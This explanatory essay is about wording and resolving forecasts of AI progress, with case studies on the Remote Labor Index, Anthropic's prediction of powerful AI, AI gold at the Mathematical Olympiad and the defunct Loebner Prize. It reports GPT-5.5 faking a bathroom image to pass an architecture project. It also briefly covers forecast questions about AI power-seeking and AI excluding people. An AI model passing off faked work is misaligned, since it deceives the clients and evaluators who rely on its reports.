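Inventing these cases is the most useful part of the exercise because it often suggests a fix to the question's wording. The growth bet's clause about earlier peaks was one such fix. But fixes can conflict with the last criterion, because each one adds words, and a forecaster with twenty minutes for a question may spend most of that time reading.

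### What "and" and "or" do to a signpost

The study's questions concern extinction, but their logic also applies to timelines. The question about AI systems shutting people out of ordinary life resolves as yes if any one of several conditions is met in a country by 2030. For instance, AI systems might freeze the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year, or keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election. Nobody could know in advance which form such an event would take, so joining the conditions with "or" prevents false negatives. But it also means the mildest condition is enough, so legal limits on some citizens' access to certain kinds of housing would count as much as exclusion from a national election.

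The question about power-seeking AI resolves yes only if developers catch a system seeking power and try to disable or destroy it, and the attempt costs more than $5 million. It would resolve no if a developer noticed the behavior and kept the system running, although that seems the more worrying outcome.

Negating a criterion that requires several conditions together produces one that is met if any of them fails. The question about aligned AI resolves as yes if, by 2070, no system meets all three of its conditions: being highly capable, doing well on alignment tests, and having experts' confidence that it is aligned. A yes could therefore mean that AI is dangerous, that it never became very capable, or only that experts weren't convinced.

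In an invented example, the mail-order forecaster puts transformative AI by 2040 at 25% and considers two events that could happen by the end of 2028. In one, AI agents earn half of all payments on a large freelance site. In the other, a large freelance site closes and blames AI. She thinks the payments would be good evidence that transformative AI will arrive by 2040, whereas a struggling company might blame AI either way. The example also assumes that, once we know whether transformative AI arrives by 2040, neither event makes the other more likely.

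| Question | Chance if transformative AI comes by 2040 | Chance if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio of a yes | Value of information (% of maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 20% | 4% | 5 | 4.9% |
| Closure | 30% | 25% | 1.2 | 0.2% |
| Payments or closure | 44% | 28% | 1.6 | 1.9% |
| Payments and closure | 6% | 1% | 6 | 1.6% |

Joining the weak sign to the strong one makes the question worse, whether with "or" or with "and". With "or", most yeses come from the closure, so a yes is weak evidence. Using "and" makes a yes slightly stronger evidence than before, but a yes almost never happens. "Or" is useful when the conditions are about equally strong evidence, and "and" is useful when one condition alone would produce too many false positives.

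### Freelance work as a finished question

The Remote Labor Index is a benchmark built from real freelance work. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis, for which professionals earned more than $140,000 in total. Human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the professional's version, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good. Mazeika and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index* (2025) reported a highest rate of 2.5%, or six projects, when the index appeared in October 2025.

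Suppose a forecaster had written this question that month: "Will an AI agent score at least 40% on the Remote Labor Index by December 31, 2026?" The question has an event, a threshold, a deadline and an obvious source, and most people would have considered it finished.

She would have had trouble choosing the threshold. A cautious person might have written 5%, which AI passed by the following summer, and few people in 2025 would have found 40% plausible. With a new benchmark, nobody knows which thresholds would make the answer too predictable. Asking about 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80% together solves this with little extra work, as long as the forecaster remembers that the answers overlap.

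Restricting the question to longer projects wouldn't have made it harder. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the success rates of the models tested in 2026 didn't fall as projects took people longer. An AI that finishes hours of human coding work in minutes can still fail to transcribe music that a professional could transcribe quickly.

### Hard cases

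Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two versions of a new model on November 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 41.3% on the index for that version, compared with 17.9% for its predecessor. If the run covered all 240 projects, 41.3% is 99 successes, three above the 40% threshold of 96. The answer to the forecaster's question would then depend on those three projects and on whether a score published by the developer counts.

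The main worry about a developer's own score is the grading. The Center for AI Safety, which created the index with Scale AI, built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human grades on older models. The judge then accepted far too much of the work of newer models. Humans accepted 6.25% of GPT-5.5's work and the automated judge accepted 17.9%. For Claude Opus 4.8 the figures were 8.33% and 18.8%. If scores were inflated by the same ratios, a model whose true score was between 14% and 18% would have appeared to reach 40%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, and a judge had to open the 3D model to discover the fake. The automated judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it would be adequate for a question about which model is best.

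Incomplete tests also make questions hard to resolve. In July 2026, Import AI (2026) gave the best score as 16.1%, while the Center for AI Safety's page gives 15.8% for the same model, Claude Fable 5. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI打工大排行* (2026), explained that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects. Thirty-five successes out of 218 make 16.1%, but the score is 14.6% if the remaining 22 of the 240 projects count as failures. The 15.8% figure matches 38 successes out of 240, so the evaluators may have finished the test later. A question with a threshold of 15% or 16% would have resolved differently depending on which of these scores the judge found.

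The evaluators also changed the conditions between October and July. They gave each agent up to 24 hours, professional software and, for most models, a budget of $50 per project, which they raised to $150 for Fable 5. A second AI agent criticized the work and sent it back for revision. Some of the rise in scores must come from the better setup. That is fine for a forecast of what AI can do, and requiring the old setup would have produced false negatives. But the question needs a spending limit, or a developer could pass by spending more on a project than any client would. Scale AI puts the median project price at $200, so even the $150 budget was reasonable.

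The projects in the index could also change. Several other benchmarks in Anthropic's table are already on a second version, and the company reports one score for only part of a test. If harder projects replaced the easy ones, a score of 40% would require more ability than it does now.

Forecasters also need to decide whether to count models that the public can't use. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and only approved organizations can use Mythos. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that nobody could independently test Mythos 5, from the previous generation. When safeguards blocked Fable 5 on a task, evaluators could count a failure or let the weaker Opus 4.8 answer instead, which happened on about 8% of tasks in one widely used set of tests. Someone forecasting when AI will reach some ability should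 count unreleased models if an outsider has tested them, but for effects on jobs, only models that employers can buy should count.

With these cases in mind, the forecaster could have written the following.

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Event | An AI agent does the projects in the Remote Labor Index with no human help beyond the client's brief and files |
| Threshold | Its work is at least as good as the professional's on 96 of the 240 projects in the October 2025 set; blocked or unattempted projects count as failures |
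| Deadline | The agent finishes by December 31, 2026, and the result appears by March 31, 2027 |
| Source | The leaderboards of the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI; the latest correction before the March date counts |
| Judge | Human evaluators whom the developer doesn't employ; a named person settles any other dispute |
| Conditions | Any software, and any model that the evaluators can test, at a total cost no higher than the professionals' pay |
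| If the source fails | The named person uses another published human grading of the same projects, or declares the question void |

Under these terms, one of the leaderboards would have to show at least 96 successes to settle the question, because Anthropic's announcement doesn't settle it by itself. The creators would have until March to publish those results.

The finished question is precise, but it is narrower than "AI can do freelance work". Brand and Burnham (*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, 2026) point out that the index's projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores wouldn't mean that AI could do whole professions. Real clients change their minds, and many don't know what they want. In the month that Anthropic reported 41.3%, Hong (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work,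 and none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. More careful wording can't remove this difference, so the forecaster has to allow for it in the likelihood ratio or add a second question about messier work.

### Making someone else's prediction testable

Some important predictions are loosely worded. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027. These would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, and the company often calls them a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A clairvoyant would need to ask many questions about what this means before judging whether the prediction came true.

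In late 2025, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave a stricter reading of Anthropic's description of powerful AI. It inferred that, with virtually no human help, such AI should be able to do AI research and development, the remote work of a typical company or laboratory in most scientific fields, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. On this reading, the prediction would be clearly false if AI systems "obviously don't seem capable of any of these" by the start of July 2027. The author invited corrections in case Anthropic had meant something else.

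This is far better than the original, but the word "any" is ambiguous. Suppose that in July 2027 AI can automate AI research but not most office jobs. Anthropic's prediction would be wrong if one failure is enough to refute it, but not if AI must fail at all three kinds of work. The post treats AI research as the minimum, which suggests judging that ability first and recording the other two separately.

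Anthropic also hadn't given a probability. "We expect" sounds like more than 50%, but in other statements the company and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said only that such systems "could" arrive. Redwood's author assumed Anthropic meant 50% and gave his own forecast as 6%. By Christiano's scoring, Redwood's author would then gain 0.9 bits if Anthropic's prediction failed, and Anthropic would gain 3.1 bits if it came true. If Anthropic had meant 25%, Redwood's author would gain only 0.3 bits from a failure.

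To avoid waiting until July 2027, the post also estimated what should happen before then by compressing the schedule of the *AI 2027* scenario to 60% of its length. On this path, AI would make research engineers 1.8 times as fast in March 2026, almost three times as fast in June and about five times as fast in September. It would almost fully automate their work by December, and all AI research by February 2027. These were one skeptic's guesses at what Anthropic ought to expect, and Anthropic never adopted them.

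Amodei had earlier predicted that AI would write 90% of code by September 2025. Redwood thought this hadn't come true, but also that it was a poor signpost. Although lines of code are easy to count, the count is hard to interpret. AI was probably already writing most of the code that Anthropic kept, yet employees estimated that it sped them up by only 20% to 40%.

Later evidence supports Anthropic's forecast more than Redwood expected. A thread quoted in *wunan's shortform* noted that heavy users of AI at a developer had reported a median speedup of two, which at face value would put progress ahead of even Redwood's compressed schedule. The thread's author suspected the reports were inflated. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic's staff now informally put the figure at about 12. Her own rough estimate is about 10, twice what the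 schedule required in September. She derives it from METR's finding that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before.

None of this meets the minimum, though. In September, METR thought Mythos 5.2 probably couldn't fully automate AI research and development, but METR was uncertain. The forecast remains open until July.

### Who decides

Resolving a question by its strict wording takes the least effort. This works well for published numbers, and both sides know in advance how the wording will apply. It works less well in cases that nobody imagined, as people found when they argued over what counted as an Olympiad gold. One response is to void every such case. Dai and colleagues told the language model that resolved their cruxes to give no answer if the evidence was indirect, the criteria were ambiguous or the date was uncertain. This suits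 a study with hundreds of questions, but a forecaster with five signposts can't spare any, particularly as the unclear outcomes are often the interesting ones.

Including a number in the criteria doesn't remove the need for judgment either. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarizes it, the threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, reading the policy alongside METR's report, thinks Anthropic has already met it. They can disagree because applying the threshold requires choosing which earlier period to compare against and judging whether AI plausibly caused the speedup.

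A named judge can settle such points and examine evidence that the public never sees. METR received extensive internal information from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, though METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted it.

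A panel depends less on one person's opinions, but it is slower and someone has to convene it. The AI Forecasting Resolution Council took requests through a form, *AI Forecasting Resolution Council Request*, and promised to say within a week whether it could accept a question and when it could rule. Panels make most sense for questions of quality, such as whether AI can do a scientist's job, and are a waste of effort for a benchmark score.

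These methods are easy to combine. The wording can settle ordinary cases, and a judge can decide the rest using a written note of what the question was meant to measure. For Anthropic's forecast, Redwood thought the company's own employees could tell fairly easily whether AI had automated AI research, while outsiders might have to wait if the best models stayed private. But employees have a stake in the answer, so an evaluator with METR's access would be a better choice. Both sides would need to agree before July 2027 that the evaluator could publish a yes or no, whatever else the company redacted.

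## The Mathematical Olympiad gold medal as a test case

Forecasters had been giving probabilities for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) since 2021. When AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025, some questions about it resolved as yes and others as no. People who agreed that it had happened still disagreed about whether they had learned anything from it.

### The contest and the Grand Challenge

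The Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for high school students. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems. They write out proofs, and expert graders give each proof up to 7 points, so a perfect score is 42. Each day's problems usually go from easy to medium to hard, so Problems 3 and 6 are usually the hard ones.

Gold goes to roughly the top 8% of contestants, silver to the next 16% and bronze to the next 24%, according to Epoch AI's preview of the 2025 contest. The score needed for gold therefore depends on how well the students do. Four complete solutions were enough in three of the previous ten years, and the other seven required five. An AI that solves four problems every year could therefore win gold one year and silver the next.

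The IMO Grand Challenge proposed preliminary terms for an AI contestant. It would receive the problems in Lean, the proof-checking language, and return proofs that Lean could verify within ten minutes. It would have as much time as a student and no internet access, but could use any amount of computing power. An incomplete proof would earn no points. The developers would have to release the system as open source before the contest began, so that others could reproduce the result and to help show that the system hadn't trained on the problems.

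### What people expected

In 2021, Paul Christiano at first thought an AI would not be able to win gold by 2025. Within a week, after looking at old problems and medal cutoffs, he put the probability at 8%, and the probability of an AI solving the hardest problem at 4%. He later explained that he had mainly been worried about a traditional theorem-proving program getting lucky in a year with a low cutoff. He thought a language model was very unlikely to solve hard problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging, because they often need an original idea.

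Eliezer Yudkowsky, who put the probability at 16% or more, called the open-source condition a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could lead to a "no" result even if the ability existed. He limited his prediction to the ability.

Most other forecasters were more doubtful than Yudkowsky. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that in a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a gold by 2025 a 2.3% chance and domain experts gave it 8.6%. Under Christiano's scoring rule, the experts scored 1.9 bits more than the superforecasters when the gold came, and Yudkowsky scored 2.8 bits more than the superforecasters.

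A market on Manifold, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, followed the bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Its price once reached 85%. Leading language models then scored below 5% on the USA's national olympiad, which has the same format, and shortly before the 2025 contest the price was down to 45%.

In its preview, Epoch AI gave AlphaProof, Google's specialized system for writing Lean proofs, a 70% chance of gold if Google released a result. It gave a 60% chance that at least one general language model would solve three problems, but only a 5% chance that one would either find a creative solution or solve Problem 3 or Problem 6.

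### Silver, gold and full marks

Google's systems had reached the silver-medal standard in July 2024, with 28 points. AlphaProof solved three problems and a companion program for geometry solved a fourth, but the computation took days. AlphaProof's three included Problem 6, which almost no students solved and which Google's paper on AlphaProof, *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, describes as the hardest in the contest.

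Problem 6 would not have counted as the hardest problem in Christiano's forecast, even without the time limit. He had wanted to choose the hardest problem after seeing the exam, but thought it better to commit to a rule in advance. His rule picked Problem 6 unless it was geometry, or unless it was algebra and Problem 3 was combinatorics. In 2024 Problem 6 was algebra and Problem 3 was combinatorics, so the rule picked Problem 3, which AlphaProof failed to solve. The rule captured what he meant quite well. AlphaProof had solved Problem 6 through a long, tedious analysis of cases, while Problem 3 required contestants to understand a deeper structure.

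On July 19, 2025, OpenAI announced a gold-level score, and Google DeepMind followed two days later. Reuters' *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition* (2025) reported that no AI system had reached the gold threshold before. Both companies' models solved Problems 1 to 5 and failed Problem 6. Each scored 35 points, the minimum for gold, so losing one point on any of the five proofs would have meant a silver.

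Neither company used a Lean prover. *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* reproduces OpenAI's account that its model read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, under the students' time limits and without tools or the internet. Google used a version of its general Gemini model, but had given it good solutions to earlier problems and hints on approaching Olympiad questions.

Christiano lost on the gold medal, but he had also given only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. In 2025 that was Problem 6, a hard combinatorics problem, and neither model solved it. His view of what is difficult for machines held up, but an AI could win gold without solving Problem 6 because the other five problems were easier.

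That view lasted until July 2026, when two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, said their models had achieved full marks at the Olympiad in Shanghai. Only seven students did so, out of a record 666 contestants counted in MAA's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026). *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) credits the first perfect AI score to Xiaohongshu, whose app is called RedNote in English. According to GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*, the companies received the problems only after the students had finished, and the Olympiad's organizers graded the proofs. An investor who tried the problems on four other models reported the full 42 points for each.

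A cheap model could also reach the medal threshold. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* reports a score of 30 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose weights anyone can download. The gold cutoff was 29 in 2026, six points lower than the year before. But a score of 30 can include at most four complete solutions, worth 28 points, so the same proofs would have missed gold under the Grand Challenge's rule against partial credit.

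### How the questions resolved

| Question | Condition that decided it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, following the bet | An AI built before the contest, including private ones | Yes |
| Manifold, public models only | Some outsiders could use the AI before the contest | No |
| Metaculus | The AI must be open source | Still open in October 2025 |
| Polymarket, 2025 | The Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize must show that an AI has won | Traded at about 0% for a yes |
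| Polymarket, 2026 | The same | 15% to 22% for a yes in August 2026 |

Christiano made the first of these easy to settle by posting detailed rules before the 2025 contest. He would accept proofs in Lean or in ordinary language, and a company's own grading if it looked defensible. He didn't intend to argue over whether a proof deserved 6 points or 7.

His strictest rules concerned the date. An AI counted as built before the contest only if the computers already existed and the developers had already written the software and chosen its settings. A company couldn't run a hundred systems and report the one that won, but it could have one system try a hundred approaches if the system itself chose among them and stayed within the time limit.

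In the discussion of the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, some traders argued that a new model should count if it won gold on the 2024 problems without having seen them. Others replied that the model did not exist before the 2024 contest. Christiano settled this by saying he would judge only the 2025 contest. He also said he would have given 10%, not 8%, if developers had been allowed to attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year, and a much higher probability if any past contest had counted. After the gold medal results, he confirmed that he had lost, and the market resolved yes.

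The question about public models raised the same date problem. Lovre (2025) resolved *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* as no on July 29, because independent tests put every public model well short of gold. A trader objected that researchers had since got gold-level answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the public could already use. Lovre replied that the researchers had given the model hints, and that people who know the solutions can steer a model toward them without meaning to. Lovre promised to pay the yes bettors double if the same prompts won gold or came close on the 2026 problems. This is a good way to settle such a dispute, because no one writing prompts in 2025 could have known the 2026 solutions.

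### The market that said no

According to the first line of the 2025 Polymarket question, it would resolve yes if any AI got a gold medal. Taken literally, this was impossible, because only people under 20 can compete. The next lines listed the Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize as the resolution sources. People traded about $1 million of contracts, and in the last trades a yes cost a tenth of a cent.

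Other Polymarket questions fit this outcome. In September 2025, two months after the golds, Polymarket's *Nothing Ever Happens AI Edition* listed an AI winning IMO gold among events that might still happen that year. By the end of the year, traders were almost certain that none of them had happened.

Neither of the named sources could easily have confirmed that an AI had won gold. The AIMO Prize offers $5 million to the first AI that reaches the gold standard in an AIMO-approved competition. It also required teams competing for its smaller prizes to publish their code, data and model parameters, and OpenAI and Google had kept their models private. The Grand Challenge required proofs in Lean, while the AIMO Prize required an AI that reads the same problems as the students and writes solutions people can read.

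On the Grand Challenge's forum, Thaman (2025) praised Google's result in *gdm claims gold medal* but doubted that a proprietary model could qualify. One participant suggested that the committee might relax the open-source and Lean conditions, since the Olympiad's graders had already verified the proofs. Thaman answered that nobody could waive agreed criteria afterward. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said the intent had been "absolutely to demand" theorem provers and open-source methods. Another participant called the challenge "sort of dead". If so, it is unclear who would have announced a winner.

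Polymarket's no and Manifold's yes were both reasonable applications of their rules, but anyone who saw only the titles would have thought the two markets were forecasting the same thing. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year* relied on the Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets, the trading firm behind the AIMO Prize, and at one point a yes cost 30 cents. In the comments on another question, Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, a trader wondered why real-money markets were at about 30% when Manifold was at 70%. Another guessed that those markets required an open-source AI. If so, much of the 40-point gap reflected expectations about what developers would publish rather than what AI could do.

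The 2026 question shows how misleading such a price can be. In June, before the contest, a yes on Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* cost 82 cents. By August, it cost between 15 and 22 cents, even though two companies had achieved perfect scores with official grading, which was better than the question seemed to require. People had traded only about $10,000 of contracts, so a few traders reading the rules more closely could have caused the fall.

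Some forecasters avoided the problem by changing the terms. In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, a LessWrong user based a bet on the Metaculus question *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) but dropped the open-source condition. The two bettors also named an arbiter in case they disagreed.

### Who should grade the proofs

OpenAI hadn't entered through the Olympiad. It had three former medalists grade each proof and finalized the scores once all three agreed. The Olympiad's own graders marked Google's proofs, and the Olympiad's president confirmed the score. Either result was enough under Christiano's rules, and Google's official result meant the bet didn't depend on OpenAI's graders.

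The mathematician Terence Tao was much stricter. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes him refusing to comment on self-reported results unless the company had disclosed its methods before the contest. He compared an AI company to a team leader who gives the students extra days, rewrites the problems to make them easier, or submits only the best of six students' answers. With any of these changes, a student who might otherwise miss bronze could reliably win gold.

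Tao's last example, a team leader who withdraws without telling anyone when no student has found a good solution, matters most for a signpost. If companies announce their successes and keep quiet about their failures, a forecaster can't tell whether AI failed or nobody tried. Epoch AI had the same worry when it made its AlphaProof forecast conditional on Google releasing a result. Google announced a score for Gemini instead, so that forecast was never tested.

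### Epoch AI's case that the gold revealed little

After the contest, Epoch AI argued that bad luck with the problems had made the contest uninformative. It used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, which run from 5 for the easiest problem on this exam to 50 for a problem he considers brutal.

| Problem | Subject | Rating | What the two models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved it, using a lot of algebra |
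| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved it by grinding through |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved it the way people do |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved it the way people do |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved it the way people do |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Didn't find the right answer |

AI systems had already solved a problem rated 30 on the USA's olympiad and one rated 40 at the 2024 IMO. The 2025 IMO had no problems rated between 25 and 50. A model that could solve problems rated up to 25 and one that could solve those rated up to 45 would both have scored 35 points, so nobody could tell from the score which kind the companies had built. The 2025 paper was unusual, as only one other since 2000 had included at least five problems rated 25 or lower, and Chen had rated only two other problems 50.

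Epoch AI also read the proofs. Problem 3 asks about functions that satisfy a divisibility condition, and it can be solved by trying the obvious step of plugging in prime numbers, as the models did. Problem 6 needed abstraction, creativity and a long chain of steps all at once, so the models' failure on it ruled out only extremely rapid progress.

Epoch AI saw reliability as the one real advance. Each model could submit only one proof per problem, and all five proofs were free of gaps. A model that solves each problem 60% of the time, independently, has only an 8% chance of solving all five, while one that solves each 95% of the time has a 77% chance.

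One weakness of the argument from ratings is that the ratings measure difficulty for people. Problem 1 was the easiest for students, who need a single insight about the sides of a triangle, but no publicly available model solved it in the independent tests. OpenAI's and Google's models took paragraphs of algebra to prove what Chen's solution covers in a sentence. Problem 1 may therefore have been one of the harder problems for an AI, and solving it may have been more of an advance than its rating suggests.

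Epoch AI's own forecast also complicates its conclusion. It had given a 5% chance that a language model would find a creative solution or solve Problem 3 or 6, and two models solved Problem 3. This met the wording of the forecast but not its spirit, since Problem 3 is normally hard and this one was only medium. Epoch AI had said beforehand that medals were a fickle measure and that the proofs would matter more, so it didn't invent that standard to explain away the result. But it had used a problem's place on the paper as a proxy for its difficulty, and "a problem that Chen rates 35 or higher" would have been a better criterion.

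### The case that the method was news

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, thought a gold alone was surprising but "not that big a deal". In *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* he was much more impressed by the method OpenAI said it had used. AlphaProof could do only mathematics, and its proofs could be checked with certainty in Lean. OpenAI said it had trained its general-purpose model with new techniques for tasks where answers are hard to check. If that was true, the same techniques might help in fields with no equivalent of Lean.

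Other evidence also suggests that the result was news. The Manifold price was 45% just before the contest, so traders hadn't taken a gold for granted, and Epoch AI's preview had predicted that language models would solve perhaps three or four problems. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the model could think for hours, compared with seconds for the company's first reasoning model. His colleague Alexander Wei said it had recognized that it had no correct solution to Problem 6, which matters to anyone deciding whether to trust an AI's proof. These are a company's descriptions of an unreleased model, though, and OpenAI published the proofs but not the method.

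How much these results should change a timeline depends on how far Olympiad problems are from research. People had argued about this before the gold medals, in the discussion of the $500 bet. Christiano thought the Olympiad was significantly easier than a scientist's work but "just not very far away". He said the hardest research problems take people roughly 100 to 1,000 times as long as Olympiad problems, and transformative research probably falls somewhere in between. A former member of South Korea's team thought the gap was larger, because Olympiad problems have short solutions and contestants know that a solution exists, whereas a researcher may spend years trying to prove a false statement. Christiano replied that not knowing whether a statement is true only about doubles the work, since a machine can try to prove and disprove it at the same time.

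The results of 2026 favor Christiano on this point. In June, researchers gave AI systems ten research-level problems from across mathematics. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that at least one system answered six or seven of them essentially correctly, but that the systems also produced a lot of garbage, which experts had to sort through. In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, sixteen months after AI had failed Problem 6 at the Olympiad. Anyone who had dismissed the gold medal because Olympiad problems are nothing like research should have been very surprised.

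Others in that discussion agreed that AI would soon be extremely good at mathematics, because a computer can check proofs and so an AI can practice without human help, but they expected such systems to be incompetent at most real-world tasks. The 2026 proofs count for much less against this view. As Gary Marcus stressed, Alpöge's proof relied on Lean, so it is evidence that AI can do extraordinary work where a machine can check every step. Testing Mowshowitz's reading of the gold would require results from a field where no machine can do that.

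## When a test or institution disappears before the question resolves

Polymarket's Olympiad question depended on a Grand Challenge committee that may no longer have been active. The risk that a test or institution will disappear grows with time, and questions about AI timelines can stay open for decades. One of the most popular, Metaculus' *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), refers to a chatbot contest that held its last event a few months before the question appeared.

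### The weakly general AI question

To count as weakly general, a single AI system has to meet four criteria, all of which a typical college-educated person could easily meet.

| What the system must do | Whether anyone can still test it |
|---|---|
| Consistently pass the kind of Turing test that the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest, required for its silver medal | Yes, but the contest is gone, so someone has to organize a test and choose its rules |
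| Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas (pronoun puzzles), such as WinoGrande | Yes, though models may have trained on the published puzzles |
| Match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of an SAT, the US college admissions exam, from about 2015 to 2020, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SATs in its training data | The old exams exist, but outsiders can't easily check the training data |
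| Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play | Yes, because the game still runs on modern computers |

The system also has to be unified enough to do things like explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or describe its progress in the game, so a collection of specialized programs would not qualify.

Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (February 2026) reported that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, considered three of the four criteria met: the Turing test by GPT-4.5, the Winograd schemas by GPT-3, and the SAT by GPT-4. That left only the Atari game. But those are three different models, and the question requires a single model to meet all four criteria. A newer model can probably do everything the older ones did, but someone still has to show that.

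A less obvious problem with the SAT criterion is that it limits how many SATs a model can be trained on. AI companies train their models on enormous amounts of web text, which very likely includes more than ten SATs, so a model could get every problem right and still fail the criterion as written.

People have also disagreed about which criterion is hardest. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a post from May 2023, picks the Turing test because it's the only criterion with an opponent, a judge who can keep pressing on any weak point they find. Andy Matuschak, writing about GPT-4, was fairly confident that a specially trained version could already meet the first three criteria, and thought the game would be the obstacle because the model was too slow to play in real time. But the terms require only the *equivalent* of 100 hours, so slowing the game down seems to be allowed.

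The question can resolve if someone demonstrates a system that meets the criteria, or if the system's developers make a "confident credible statement" that it does. If people dispute whether a system qualifies, the question's author chooses two AI experts and the three of them vote. The answer is then the date when someone first publicly described the system and its abilities, which may be long before the vote. For example, a vote in 2028 could set the answer to a date in 2026.

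A developer's general claim to have built AGI isn't enough to resolve the Metaculus question. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who said of GPT-6 Astra in September, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He named no definition or test. Even if he is right about AGI, the question would still be open, because he didn't say that Astra could pass a Loebner-type test or explore 24 rooms of an Atari game.

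In the second half of 2026, Metaculus still listed the question as open. Its roughly 1,800 forecasters had a median date of September 3, 2027, and the middle 50% of their forecasts ran from September 2026 to November 2029. In a June listing, the median had been June 2028. In 2023, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the forecasters had expected such a system by 2026. The expected date became later even though AI improved a great deal in those three years. The remaining criteria may be harder than forecasters thought, or forecasters may have come to doubt that anyone would run the tests.

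### How the Loebner Prize worked and ended

Hugh Loebner, an American inventor, launched the Loebner Prize in 1990 with the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies. In the standard format, a judge exchanged typed messages with a program and a person at the same time, then tried to tell which was which. Each year, the program that seemed most human won a bronze medal and a few thousand dollars. Loebner also offered two larger prizes that no program ever won: $25,000 and a silver medal for a program that judges couldn't tell from a person in a text conversation, and $100,000 and a gold medal for one that could also handle images and sound. The contest was to end once a program won the gold medal.

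Many AI researchers disliked the Loebner Prize contest, which tended to reward tricks and evasions more than understanding. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, called it a publicity stunt and offered a prize to anyone who could stop it.

The Loebner Prize's rules changed often. In 2003 judges had five minutes with each contestant, but from 2010 they had 25 minutes with each pair of one program and one person. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* describes the 2018 final, which had four judges, four programs and four people. Each program faced 100 minutes of questioning over four rounds and needed to fool half the judges to win silver. Mitsuku, the chatbot that won bronze, fell far short of that.

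Loebner died in 2016, and the contest last took place in 2019. That year, the organizers dropped the human contestants. Members of the public, including schoolchildren, chatted with 17 programs that they knew were programs and voted for their favorites. Mitsuku won again.

### Why one question survived

In September 2021, two years after that last event, Metaculus opened another question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021). It was due to stay open until March 2025, but Metaculus resolved it as ambiguous after 33 days, presumably because the contest no longer existed.

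Only five people had made forecasts. Their combined median was July 2031, and they put 0.5% on a date after 2100. If they had been forecasting what the contest's organizers would do, they should have given a good deal of weight to the medal never being awarded. They seem to have been forecasting when an AI would be good enough to win it. Most readers of such a question want to know that, but it isn't the question in the title.

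The weakly general AI question survived because it requires a *type* of test, which anyone can organize, whereas the medal question required an award from one organization. Drafters can check for this weakness by imagining that every organization named in a question closes tomorrow and asking whether a clairvoyant could still answer it. For the medal question, she could say only that nobody will ever award the medal, which reveals nothing about AI.

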